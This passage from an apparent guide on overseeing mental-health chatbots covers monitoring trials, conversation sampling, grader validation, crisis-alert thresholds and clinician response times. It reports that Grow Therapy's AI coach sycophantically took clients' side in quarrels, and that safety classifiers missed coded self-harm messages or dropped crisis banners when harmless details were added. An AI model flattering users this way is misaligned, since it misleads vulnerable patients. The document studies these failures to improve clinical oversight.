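The 2025 trial of Therabot, which Jacobson's team ran at Dartmouth, shows what reading every conversation involves. The team recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). Of these, 106 received Therabot and 104 were in a control group without it (Dartmouth, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

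Clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's responses and contacted participants when something went wrong. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

That makes about 27,600 messages from users (106 × 260) and 28 interventions, or one intervention for roughly every 980 messages. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff had about 2,000 messages to read for each intervention. At ten seconds a message, reading all the messages from both sides would take around 150 hours.

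Those hours were useful because 15 safety concerns arose, even though the trial had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. At the same rate, a service with 1,000 patients would have about 140 in four weeks, or five a day. Use of the app also rose in the middle of the night. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said the team had to be equipped to intervene "possibly right away", but a clinician who reads everything the next morning cannot do that.

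Symptoms improved more with Therabot than in the control group, falling by an average of 51% among people with depression. But the trial tested Therabot together with the staff who monitored it, so the results do not show that the chatbot would be safe without them. The 28 interventions also cover only the problems that staff noticed. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot was in beta testing as of July 2026, and further trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start.

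### Limbic Care alongside NHS group therapy

Limbic Care, the CBT chatbot that Leanne might open from her patient portal, has run under lighter supervision in ordinary NHS care. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, followed 244 patients in eleven online CBT groups at five NHS Talking Therapies services. Therapists offered the app to everyone at the first session. The 150 patients who accepted did their exercises in conversation with the chatbot, and the other 94 used worksheets. Chatbot and worksheet users attended the same sessions and did exercises their clinician had assigned.

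Software monitored every conversation for risk and inappropriate replies, and Limbic's research team monitored both the conversations and the software. The treating clinicians chose the exercises, but the study does not describe them reading the chats. Supervising the tool was largely the supplier's job, so the consent form should name the company's researchers among those who can read a patient's messages.

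App users attended nearly two more sessions than the others. Their dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower, and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. But patients chose whether to use the app, and those who did may have been more committed from the start. The researchers adjusted for symptoms, gender and sexuality, but could not adjust for income or motivation. Patients who completed more exercises in the app also did better, but this would be likely even if the app had no effect, because people who drop out early have less time to complete exercises. Only 19% of the 150 were still working through the material in week six. Limbic funded the study and employed or paid all but one of the researchers.

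Even if the app caused the whole improvement, the study could not show what the monitoring contributed. Habicht and colleagues do not report how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read or how many contained a harmful reply.

### How few studies monitor conversations

Limbic Care and Therabot are unusual in having any human monitoring. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe human oversight in only seven of the 21 studies they reviewed, and most of the others reported no human monitoring while people were using the tool. Oversight in the seven varied widely, from counsellors supervising a chatbot's replies in real time to a research team only staying in touch with participants. In two others, moderators checked flagged content.

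Only two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event would be for a chatbot. Most of the tools were at an early stage, and commercial products may have unpublished safeguards. Still, a study in which nobody read the conversations provides very weak evidence that they were safe.

Review by exception can create a similar blind spot. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a chatbot from the American company Spring Health with 125 people for two weeks. A safety classifier, set to be over-cautious, raised ten alerts. Clinicians read each flagged conversation within two hours and decided that none needed a phone call. This is a manageable workload, although the study had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts. But the classifier screened what participants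 wrote for signs of danger, so it would not have caught the chatbot giving bad advice in answer to an ordinary question about work.

Having no alerts is even harder to interpret. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot that added a chatbot to group CBT for students, therapists could watch the exchanges and receive warnings of harmful content, but no warnings came. Someone has to read unflagged conversations to tell whether there was no harmful content or the software missed it.

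### Grow Therapy's 352,649 conversations

Grow Therapy, an American company whose network includes more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, reads some unflagged conversations. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervises an AI coach that clients use between therapy sessions. The account covers about ten months of use and 352,649 conversations. The researchers consider it impractical to review every message at this scale, partly because people are poor at watching for rare errors.

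The company first limits what the coach may do. It can help clients reflect and practise skills from established therapies. The company instructs it not to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through trauma or handle a crisis, and the coach refers clients to their therapist for these. A separate model checks messages for signs of danger as they arrive and can pause the conversation and notify the therapist.

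An automated grader then scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Psychologists and clinical social workers read a subset, which they draw in several ways:

- conversations in which the safety system intervened come first
- conversations with low scores, and unusually long ones, have a higher chance of selection
- a random sample of unflagged conversations provides a baseline

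Reviewers found that the coach sycophantically took clients' side in their quarrels with other people. It accepted their description of the other person and did not help them consider their own part. For example, in a mock conversation in the paper, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and within a few replies the coach calls the friendship draining and approves a break.

The company traced the problem partly to the coach's memory. When the model had access to a long conversation history, its replies increasingly reflected the client's view of events. Engineers shortened the history it could use, and later evaluation showed less sycophancy. Scult and colleagues do not report how much less, or whether the coach became more likely to lose useful details, such as an exercise the therapist had set.

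Sycophancy could also distort the company's measures of success. The automated grader rated clients' language as more hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations. People may well sound happier after a coach has agreed with them, so a service should not use hopefulness to judge whether the advice was good.

### What the fourfold difference leaves open

Reviewers confirmed lower quality in conversations the grader flagged about four times as often as in unflagged ones, so clinicians are more likely to find problems if they read the flagged conversations. But this ratio does not show what share of all poor conversations the grader finds, because unflagged conversations usually far outnumber flagged ones.

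Let *f* be the share of conversations that the grader flags. If a flagged conversation is four times as likely to be poor, then:

share of poor conversations flagged = 4*f* ÷ (4*f* + 1 − *f*)

| Conversations flagged | Poor conversations among the flagged | Poor conversations left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |

Grow Therapy would have to flag a fifth of all conversations, or about 70,000, for its flags to include even half of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captures "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but they do not report the share flagged, so nobody outside the company can check. They also do not report how many conversations clinicians read, how many of those were poor, or how many poor ones the system missed.

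Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They had an incentive to describe their successes, and the company fixed both of the faults they discuss in detail. Their account is good evidence that clinicians reading a well-chosen subset of conversations can find a fault and get it corrected, but much weaker evidence that the coach is safe. A service considering the product should ask for the missing numbers, which the company's review records should contain.

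### How many conversations to sample

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is the only routine way to estimate what the software misses, and the sample has to be large. Suppose a reviewer at Leanne's service reads 300 random conversations and finds no harmful reply. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to Woebot's replies, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 300 would contain no harmful replies. In a service with 10,000 conversations a week, that would mean almost 100 with a harmful reply.

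The reviewer would need about 3,000 clean conversations to lower the limit to 0.1%. A small service can accumulate them over several months, but an update to the language model restarts the count. These limits also hold only if the reviewer recognises every harmful reply.

Random samples are especially poor at finding rare mistakes. If Therabot's staff had read only 300 random replies, they would have had about a 13% chance of seeing any of the 13 that needed correction. A tool with Therabot's error rate would also have about a one-in-three chance of producing 2,207 replies with no errors, as Woebot did, although the two teams counted slightly different kinds of faults.

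A service therefore needs both targeted and random reading, and it must keep the two counts separate. In this invented week, clinicians read all the flagged conversations and a random 300 of the rest:

| | Total | Read | Poor among those read | Estimated poor in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 300 | 6 | 190 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 106 | 290 |

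An estimated 2.9% of conversations were poor. Dividing the 106 poor conversations clinicians found by the 800 they read gives 13%, which is too high because they read every flagged conversation but only about one in 32 of the others. The flags caught 100 of an estimated 290 poor conversations, or about a third. The estimate for the unflagged group is based on only six poor conversations, so the true number in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 410. Reading more unflagged conversations would give a firmer estimate.

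A few heavy users should also not dominate the sample. One way to prevent this is to pick patients at random and then one conversation from each, so that a patient who writes twice a week is as likely to be reviewed as one who writes every night. Results from this sample describe patients rather than conversations, so the reviewer should not combine them with the figures above.

### Checking an automated grader against clinicians

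A grader that reads every conversation is useful only if its ratings roughly match those of good clinicians, which requires the clinicians to agree with one another. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three licensed clinicians rated 267 AI responses on seven qualities and agreed exactly in 96% of cases on whether a response was adequate. The clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, who scored whole conversations from 1 to 10, agreed far less. A service will probably get more consistent ratings if it asks clinicians to judge a specific fault as acceptable or not, rather than to give a score out of ten.

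The check itself has five steps:

1. Collect conversations from the service's own patients, some at random and some that the grader scored badly. Add invented ones for dangers too rare to appear.
2. Have two clinicians score each conversation without seeing the grader's score or each other's.
3. Ask a third clinician to settle any disagreements.
4. Compare the grader with the agreed verdicts, separately for each kind of fault.
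5. Repeat the comparison whenever the grader's instructions, rubric or underlying model changes.

Suppose the clinicians score 300 random conversations:

| | Clinicians: poor | Clinicians: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: poor | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Grader: acceptable | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| Total | 40 | 260 | 300 |

The grader agrees with the clinicians on 270 of the 300, or 90%. But a useless grader that passed everything would agree on 260, or 87%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

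kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 74%, so kappa is 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The useless grader would score 0. Kappa does not show whether the grader more often misses poor conversations or wrongly flags good ones, so the service should also calculate sensitivity, the share of poor conversations that the grader catches. This grader catches 30 of 40, or 75%.

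In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on ASTRA, a grader that looks for eight kinds of risky behaviour by the user or the chatbot. Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations, some with obvious danger and some with only hints of it. Two raters coded the conversations, and a third settled the 6% of ratings on which the two disagreed.

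ASTRA flagged every conversation in which a user showed signs of self-harm, but it detected only 74% of the cases in which the chatbot responded badly to a user's thoughts of self-harm. Its overall accuracy in the second category was still 94%, because most conversations contained no such response and were easy to classify. A service that looked only at accuracy would overlook this weakness. There were so few bad responses that the true sensitivity for detecting them could be anywhere from 54% to 90%.

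Halfway through, the researchers added an instruction about harm to minors. In the next 50 conversations, ASTRA's sensitivity to rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the chatbot was 55%, down from 79%. The numbers are small, so the drop may be chance, but it is a good reason not to skip the fifth step after a minor edit.

Invented conversations are useful for testing rare dangers, but real patients misspell words, change the subject and refer to things they wrote last week. Grow Therapy compares its grader with clinicians' ratings of sampled conversations, which is the right method, but it has not published the level of agreement. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes another grader, validated on 116 CBT dialogues annotated by experts. A supplier's test on someone else's conversations is a reasonable starting point, but the service should still test the grader on its own.

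### Full chats, summaries or alerts

Leanne's PWP reads her messages to find out how she is, not to check the app. The service has to decide whether to give the PWP Leanne's full conversations, a summary of them or only the safety alerts.

Full access provides the most information. The PWP can see that Leanne did the worry exercise on Monday, gave up on Tuesday and asked the app four times whether her manager was angry with her. Those repeated requests for reassurance might be more useful in the next session than her GAD-7 score. Grow Therapy gives therapists this access, along with alerts and a switch to turn the coach off for a client.

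Leanne may write less honestly if she knows that her PWP reads every line. She may leave out that she is drinking more, or that she finds the exercises patronising. Jacobson told Dartmouth that people seemed comfortable with Therabot because it would not judge them. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study of 19 people who used generative AI for their mental health, participants described it as an emotional sanctuary. Neither study compared what people write when a clinician can and cannot read it, so the size of this effect is unknown. Some patients may write more freely if they know a clinician will read it, because they want their therapist to know something they find hard to say aloud.

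Relying on safety alerts alone protects privacy best. However, Leanne's avoidance of the office phone would not trigger one, so the PWP might not learn of it until she mentioned it. Alerts are therefore enough for a tool that only sends reminders and fixed lessons, but not for one that discusses patients' problems with them.

A summary is a reasonable compromise for most services, provided the clinician can check it. Therapists who tried TheraTrack, a tool that summarises clients' homework, trusted it partly because they could easily compare its summaries with the underlying data, according to *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026). Leanne's summary could link each statement to the chat passage it came from, so that when something is unclear the PWP reads only those few lines.

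One therapist in that study would show clients selected charts but "would not want them reading the AI summaries". This is understandable if a summary contains tentative clinical ideas, but a patient is well placed to notice errors in it, and she may write more openly if she knows exactly what her clinician will receive. The service could avoid this conflict by keeping the shared summary factual and leaving interpretation to the PWP's notes. The summary would include the exercises she did, the problems she raised and her own words on anything important.

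If the PWP can open every conversation, Leanne may assume that they do, and a coroner may assume the same. The service should therefore tell her what the PWP will read and what they could read: "Your therapist reads a summary before each session and can open the full conversation if something in it worries them."

The clinical reviewer rarely needs to know who Leanne is, so software can remove her name, employer and other identifying details before the reviewer sees a sampled conversation. The service should keep a code that links the conversation to her, because a reviewer who finds a suicidal message that had been missed has to be able to reach her that day.

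## Detecting danger and getting a clinician to respond

A reviewer who finds a missed suicidal message can ring the patient that day, but if the patient sent it on Saturday night and the reviewer reads it on Tuesday, the call may come too late. Services therefore also need software that checks messages as they arrive, and someone to act on its alerts. Suppliers mostly publish figures about the software. On the limited evidence available, however, the software misses fewer people than services fail to reach after an alert, because nobody is on duty or the patient does not answer the phone.

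### One message in Grow Therapy's coach

Marcus, an invented client in Ohio, sees a therapist through Grow Therapy. At 11:40 on a Friday night he writes to the company's AI coach that he can't keep doing this and that everyone would be better off without him.

Scult and colleagues explain that two language models receive Marcus's message at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply. The other checks only for danger, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence from a partner and medical emergencies. *Building coach*, a post by Smalley on the company's engineering blog, says both models can also draw on context such as earlier chats and summaries of therapy sessions. Context matters because "I can't keep doing this" could be about a job, though the rest of his message makes that unlikely.

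The safety model's verdict determines what he sees next:

| Level of concern | Example | What the coach does | What the therapist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A bad day at work | Sends its reply | Access to the chat, unless the client has made it private |
| Moderate | A gambling problem, or conflict with a partner | Asks follow-up questions, such as whether the client feels safe at home, and suggests sources of help | The same |
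| Serious | Active suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Stops the conversation and shows crisis contacts | An alert, and the decision whether to switch the coach back on |

Marcus's message is serious, so the coach stops and shows him the number of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the American national helpline. An alert also appears in his therapist's online dashboard, and the therapist can read what he wrote even if he had turned on private mode, which normally hides his chats. But Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, states that nobody monitors conversations live. Until the therapist next opens the dashboard, Marcus will get human help only if he asks for it.

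After seeing the alert, the therapist should contact him, assess the risk, write or update a safety plan, and consider whether he needs more intensive care. The therapist then decides whether he can use the coach again. Smalley says Grow's clinical team also checks whether these pauses were justified and can restore access after a false alarm. The automated grader that scores every conversation also looks for dangers the safety model missed and reports them to the same team.

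### Stopping the chat or letting it continue

Stopping the chat keeps a language model from trying to manage a suicidal crisis, but it also cuts Marcus off just after he has admitted something difficult. Ash, a mental health chatbot from the American company Slingshot AI, instead shows a banner with crisis contacts when its classifier confirms a suicide risk, and the conversation continues under closer monitoring for up to five turns (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). This works better for someone who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago and wants to talk about it. Neither company's paper compares how users fare after a pause with how they fare after a banner.

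Whether the system should stop the chat probably depends on how soon a person will respond. Stopping is easy to defend if a clinician will ring within ten minutes, but if nobody will see the alert until Monday, the patient needs more than a locked screen. A crisis page that clinicians have written in advance, with a button that dials the helpline, would give the patient something to do without leaving the conversation to a language model.

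Stopping the chat also makes false alarms more harmful. Grow's clinical reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The mistake is understandable, because someone having a panic attack may write that her heart is pounding, she can't breathe and she thinks she is dying. But panic is a common reason for therapy, and treatment often teaches patients that the attacks are frightening but not dangerous. An app that responds to an attack by stopping the chat and showing an emergency number teaches them that the attacks are dangerous.

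The company recalibrated the relevant thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that a later evaluation found fewer unnecessary interruptions and no loss in the detection of genuine danger, but they give no figures for either. The second finding is hard to establish. If an evaluation includes 50 real emergencies, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% means missing two or three more of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A service should ask how many real emergencies the supplier used to check a change like this.

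### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a service has 3,000 conversations a week, of which 15 involve real danger. That is one in 200. Its classifier has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, as in the middle row of this table. The other two rows show plausible results of lowering or raising the threshold for an alert:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Missed a week | Share of alerts that are real |
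|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 94% | 14.6 | 179 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Middle | 90% | 98% | 13.5 | 60 | 1.5 | 18% |
| High | 75% | 99.5% | 11.3 | 15 | 3.8 | 43% |

At the middle setting, clinicians receive about 73 alerts a week, or ten a day, and four in five are false. One or two dangerous conversations a week trigger no alert, which adds up to 78 a year.

Lowering the threshold would cut the yearly misses to about 23 but add 119 false alerts a week. If a clinician needs ten minutes to read each alert and record a decision, finding one more person in danger would take 20 extra hours a week. Lowering the threshold was much more worthwhile at referral, where danger was six times as common in the earlier example. Raising the threshold here would save about seven and a half hours a week, but the software would miss two more dangerous conversations.

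Using two thresholds softens this choice. At the low threshold, the tool could ask a direct question, such as "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?", without stopping the chat or calling anyone. It would alert a clinician at the middle threshold or if the patient answers yes. Most of the 179 false alerts would then lead only to an unnecessary question for the patient. Some people in danger will answer no, so that answer should never cancel an alert.

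The threshold for flagging a conversation often depends on how many clinicians have time to review. When Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash, a language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the September 2025 conversations that the model had flagged at least once and the app's own classifier had missed. For the December conversations, the researchers required three flags out of four because the looser rule had produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep up with. This was a research audit, but a service with live alerts will face the same pressure. If it raises the threshold to cope, it should estimate how many more dangerous conversations it will miss and have its clinical safety officer agree to that number.

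### How well classifiers perform

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well a classifier will work in a service. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, a review of reviews, covers six studies of suicidal thoughts, three using social media posts and three using fictional patients. Three of the six reported accuracy, which ranged from 87% to 95%. In the service with 3,000 conversations, software that never raised an alert would be 99.5% accurate.

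Limbic's risk model scored an F1 of 0.69 on a dataset of 2,626 messages, according to Innolitics. The consultancy adds that the dataset sizes seem to include messages used to tune the models as well as to test them. As with the company's output check, the F1 score alone does not show what share of dangerous messages the model misses. If there were 15 dangerous conversations a week, a model with this score could miss one or two, or it could miss six.

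F1 also depends on the share of test messages that are dangerous. The classifier in the middle row of the table would score 0.93 on a collection in which a third of the messages were dangerous, but 0.31 on the service's own conversations. A service therefore cannot compare Limbic's 0.69 with another supplier's score unless it knows this share for both tests.

Evidence from live use is more helpful. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a much simpler system at Cerebral, an American telehealth company. The test covered 102,471 messages that patients sent to their clinicians, rather than to a chatbot, in October 2022. The software first searched for crisis terms, then applied a statistical model to the messages that contained one. About 0.55% of all messages involved a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts,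 self-harm or domestic violence.

The reported sensitivity was 97.5%, and two-thirds of the alerts were correct. However, the paper's counts conflict. Its table lists 28 crises among the messages without any of the crisis terms, but its analysis of failures mentions only four. If the table is right, the system caught about 93% of crises. The crisis terms did not include "tired of being alive", for example.

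The system did far worse in an earlier test, wrongly flagging 88% of the harmless messages. The researchers had taken many of those messages from the week before a patient's crisis, when even harmless remarks can sound ominous. The choice of harmless examples in a supplier's test can therefore make a classifier look better or worse than it is, and a buyer should ask where they came from.

More recent figures come from Ash, a generative chatbot. In 20,000 conversations that users had agreed to share for research, clinicians confirmed 80 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The auditing model also flagged 456 others that the classifier had caught. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught at most 85% of the genuine cases that the auditing model flagged.

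The chatbot gave crisis contacts in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. One user had explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot decoded the message and gave crisis contacts. This is a good reason to use two systems that can fail in different ways.

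The researchers also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing what the software had decided. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot gave crisis contacts in all six. The auditing model also identified all six, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot. Their measure of success is also modest, since it requires only that the user received a helpline number, not that anyone spoke to them.

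Irrelevant details can stop a safety feature from working. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a fictional 27-year-old who told ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A crisis banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case left out his normal test results, and in none of the 16 when it included them. Services can test their own tool by adding harmless details to a message that should trigger an alert and checking that the alert still appears.

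Grow says its coach correctly identifies 99% of potential safety concerns. Smalley's post does not explain how Grow measured this, so the figure cannot be compared with the others.

### Ten alerts and no phone calls

In the two-week pilot of Spring Health's chatbot, 8% of participants triggered an alert and none needed a phone call. Graupensperger and colleagues report that five of the ten alerts were for possible harm to self, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. The alerts for possible harm to self concerned matters such as a panic attack, the death of a loved one or feeling like a burden, and none involved suicidal thoughts.

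Even if ten alerts in a row are false alarms, about a quarter of such alerts could still be real. The study also excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts and anyone already in therapy, so its participants were quite unlike Marcus.

Alerts were much more common in a study that admitted people with suicidal thoughts. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested Sona, an American wellness chatbot backed by a team of counsellors. In the second phase, which required at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 172 of 650 participants (26%) triggered an alert within 30 days. They produced 284 alerts, 50 from conversations and the rest from the PHQ-9. A service that planned its cover around the pilot's 8% could be badly understaffed.

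### When the therapist is not at work

Marcus's therapist sees clients for 20 hours a week, which is 12% of the total hours, so an alert sent at a random time will usually arrive when the therapist is not working. Even a full-time therapist is off duty for three-quarters of the week. If Marcus's therapist next opens the dashboard at 9 a.m. on Monday, more than 57 hours will have passed since Marcus wrote. If the therapist is on leave, the delay could be two weeks.

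Grow Therapy leaves this problem largely to its therapists. Its *Clinical Risk Consultation Request* page reminds them that they are independent contractors with full responsibility for decisions about their clients' safety. They can ask the company's clinical risk team for advice, but that team does not handle emergencies and usually replies within one or two business days. The page also says the team will be unavailable from 23 December to 5 January. The coach can still raise alerts during that time, and each therapist has to arrange for someone to see them.

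A duty team can respond much faster. Before Cerebral introduced its software, patients' chat messages waited more than nine hours on average for a response. Once the software sent alerts to a team of crisis specialists, the typical wait before a specialist assessed a message was 8 to 13 minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues show that the software caused almost all of that delay, because the specialists usually picked up an alert within a minute. Sona's counsellors began trying to reach people about 11 minutes after an alert on average, and never took longer than 58 minutes.

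Both teams used a shared messaging channel. At Sona, the first counsellor to take a case marked it with a pair-of-eyes emoji. This prevents two people from ringing the same patient, and an unmarked alert shows that nobody has started. But a team can respond quickly only during its working hours. Sona's counsellors covered weekday business hours at first, and later 24 hours a day, five days a week.

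The treating clinician still has an important role. Marcus's therapist knows that he has a brother nearby, what has helped him before and how he sounds when he is seriously unwell, whereas a duty clinician has only the record. Marcus may also talk more honestly to someone he trusts. It is probably best for a duty clinician to respond first and the treating clinician to take over on their next working day.

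In Leanne's service, the rule might look like this:

1. An alert rings the duty clinician's phone. If they do not accept it within five minutes, it goes to a second clinician and then to the on-call manager.
2. The duty clinician reads the conversation and any safety plan, and phones the patient within 15 minutes of the alert.
3. If the patient does not answer, the clinician sends a text and tries again, then follows the procedure for people they cannot reach.
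4. The duty clinician records what happened and sends it to the PWP, who must confirm that they have read it.
5. The PWP contacts the patient on the next working day and decides whether they can use the app again. A named deputy does this when the PWP is away.

The fourth step guards against the treating clinician assuming that the duty team has dealt with everything. Occasional mock alerts, including some at night, can show whether the first step works.

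A small service may not be able to staff such a rota. It could pay a larger provider to cover nights and weekends, or arrange for alerts to go to the local crisis team. If it can do neither, it should switch off open-ended chat when nobody is on duty and leave only fixed exercises and crisis numbers. This removes much of the tool's appeal at night, but a service should be cautious about inviting people to confide in it when it cannot respond.

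### People who do not answer

Sona's counsellors acted within minutes but reached only 25 of the 81 people who triggered an alert in the first phase (31%) and 73 of the 172 who did in the second (42%). By the second phase, they had added text messages and longer hours, but the participants were also different, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

At a contact rate of 42%, clinicians at the service with 3,000 conversations a week would reach about six of the 15 people in danger. The classifier would miss one or two, and about eight would be flagged but not reached by phone. Raising the classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 97% would help clinicians reach less than one more person every two weeks, while raising the contact rate to 70% would help them reach almost four more every week.

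That comparison probably overstates the problem for an established service. The app had told Sona's participants that someone would phone if their answers raised safety concerns, but they came from online research panels and probably did not know the counsellors who called. Patients who know their clinic are more likely to answer. Still, a service should measure its own contact rate before it spends money on a better classifier.

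When someone doesn't answer a clinician's call, the clinician has to judge how much danger the person may be in. Sona's team emailed crisis contacts and called up to three more times over the next three days. If the danger was acute, the counsellors could also contact the person's emergency contact or ask local emergency services for a welfare check at the person's home. Grow advises its therapists to try the client first and then the emergency contact. It also advises them to consider the breach of confidentiality and what a police visit may mean in some communities.

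Before a patient first uses the tool, the service must collect the details these steps require, including a mobile number, a current address, an emergency contact and permission to send texts. Patients should also know which number the service will call from, since many people ignore unknown callers. An online therapist in New York who dials 911 for Marcus in Ohio will reach New York's dispatchers, so the therapist needs the direct number for Marcus's local emergency service on file.

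An anonymous tool may encourage people to speak openly, but a care service has to be able to find the patients it is responsible for, and anonymity prevents that. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Sentiment Changes Among Repeat Users of Digital Peer Support* (Sedaghati, Stetsenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Supportiv, an American peer-support chat with live human moderators. Supportiv collects no identifying details, so its moderators can only send people in crisis links to professional services.

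### Suicide answers on an online PHQ-9

Many alerts come from questionnaires. A patient who fills in the PHQ-9 on paper in a waiting room sees a clinician minutes later. If a patient fills it in online on Sunday evening before a Wednesday session, it may be three days before anyone sees the answer about death or self-harm.

Such answers are common. In Sona's two phases, 13% and 20% of participants reported at least some of these thoughts when they joined. The question predicts poorly for any one person, but the answers are still informative. *Circumstances of suicide after registration with a national digital mental health service* cites a large study in which patients who frequently had such thoughts were five times more likely to die by suicide within a year than those who had none. Dropping the question, as Kaiser's e-visit did, removes the alert without reducing the danger to the patient.

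Modern Health, an American company that provides therapy through employers, sends anyone who reports such thoughts an automatic email with crisis contacts and asks further questions to check for immediate danger. But the company's *What does the alert icon next to my client's name indicate?* gives therapists up to 72 hours to reach out, even when the answers suggest an immediate safety concern. If a client ignores two attempts, the therapist doesn't have to do more, because the company's own team also contacts the client. A therapist who has not yet met the client can send a standard introduction that does not mention the answers.

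Three days may be acceptable for a passing thought of death that the therapist already knows about, but it is much too long for someone who has just reported immediate danger. Grow gives better advice on new clients, suggesting that the therapist contact them before the first session, acknowledge their answers, share crisis resources and keep the appointment.

Sona narrowed the gap more simply, by offering the PHQ-9 only when counsellors were on duty. A service can schedule questionnaires, unlike patients' messages to a chatbot. Leanne's questionnaire could open on the morning of her session and close in time for her PWP to read it. For patients who can only manage evenings, the form could show follow-up questions at once and alert the duty clinician to any sign of immediate danger.

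If 600 patients completed the PHQ-9 every week and 13% scored above zero on its question about thoughts of death or self-harm, the service would get 78 alerts a week. Many would come from the same patients, whose clinicians have already discussed these thoughts with them. The service could send the duty clinician only new or worsening answers and signs of immediate danger, and leave stable answers for the next session. This is safe only if the patient has an up-to-date safety plan and the clinician asks about the answer at that session.

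### What to tell patients about response times

Grow Therapy's *Use coach in the iOS mobile app* warns clients that the coach is not a crisis tool and that the company does not monitor it in real time. It adds that the coach will alert their provider if it detects a safety concern. This is accurate, but the page does not say how soon the provider will respond. Marcus could reasonably take "alert your provider" to mean that his therapist will ring him tonight.

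Patients need a time, and it must be one that the service meets on its worst day and not only on an average one. Leanne's service, if it had duty cover only on weekdays, might tell her when she signs up:

"If the app detects signs that you may be in danger, it will stop and show you numbers to call. From 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, a clinician will also try to phone you within 15 minutes. At other times, nobody will see the alert until 9 a.m. on the next working day. The app sometimes misses danger, so please don't wait for us to call. Ring 999 in an emergency, or ring 111 and choose the mental health option."

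The patient will probably have forgotten this months later, so the crisis screen should repeat it with the actual day and time. "A clinician will see this on Monday at 9 a.m." is much harder to misunderstand late on a Friday night than "We have notified your care team." If the tool has a private mode, patients should know before using it that safety alerts override it. They should also know that the software can raise false alarms, that a phone call does not mean they are in trouble, and how to get the app back afterwards.

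## Tracking progress and changing the level of care

Most patients who don't benefit from an app will never trigger a safety alert. Leanne's PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores each fell by one point over six sessions, and nothing she wrote suggested she was in danger. Her PWP could see that the treatment wasn't working only because the service had kept giving her the same questionnaires.

### Scores at every session

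Before the English programme began, most therapy services gave patients questionnaires only at the start and end of treatment. Many patients left earlier than planned, so services had no final scores for them. Researchers later found that these patients had tended to do less well, which means services had been overestimating their results.

NHS England (2018) asks for patients' scores at every session, so if someone stops coming, the service still has the scores from their last session. Patients fill in the PHQ-9, an anxiety questionnaire and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale (WSAS), which measures how much their problems interfere with work, home, leisure and relationships. The service now has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment.

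An app has no sessions, so the service has to decide when patients complete questionnaires. Weekly is sensible for the PHQ-9, which asks about the past two weeks, so daily scores would add little. Patients can answer through a link in a text message, but NHS England expects someone to act on any deterioration in those answers even if the patient misses the next appointment.

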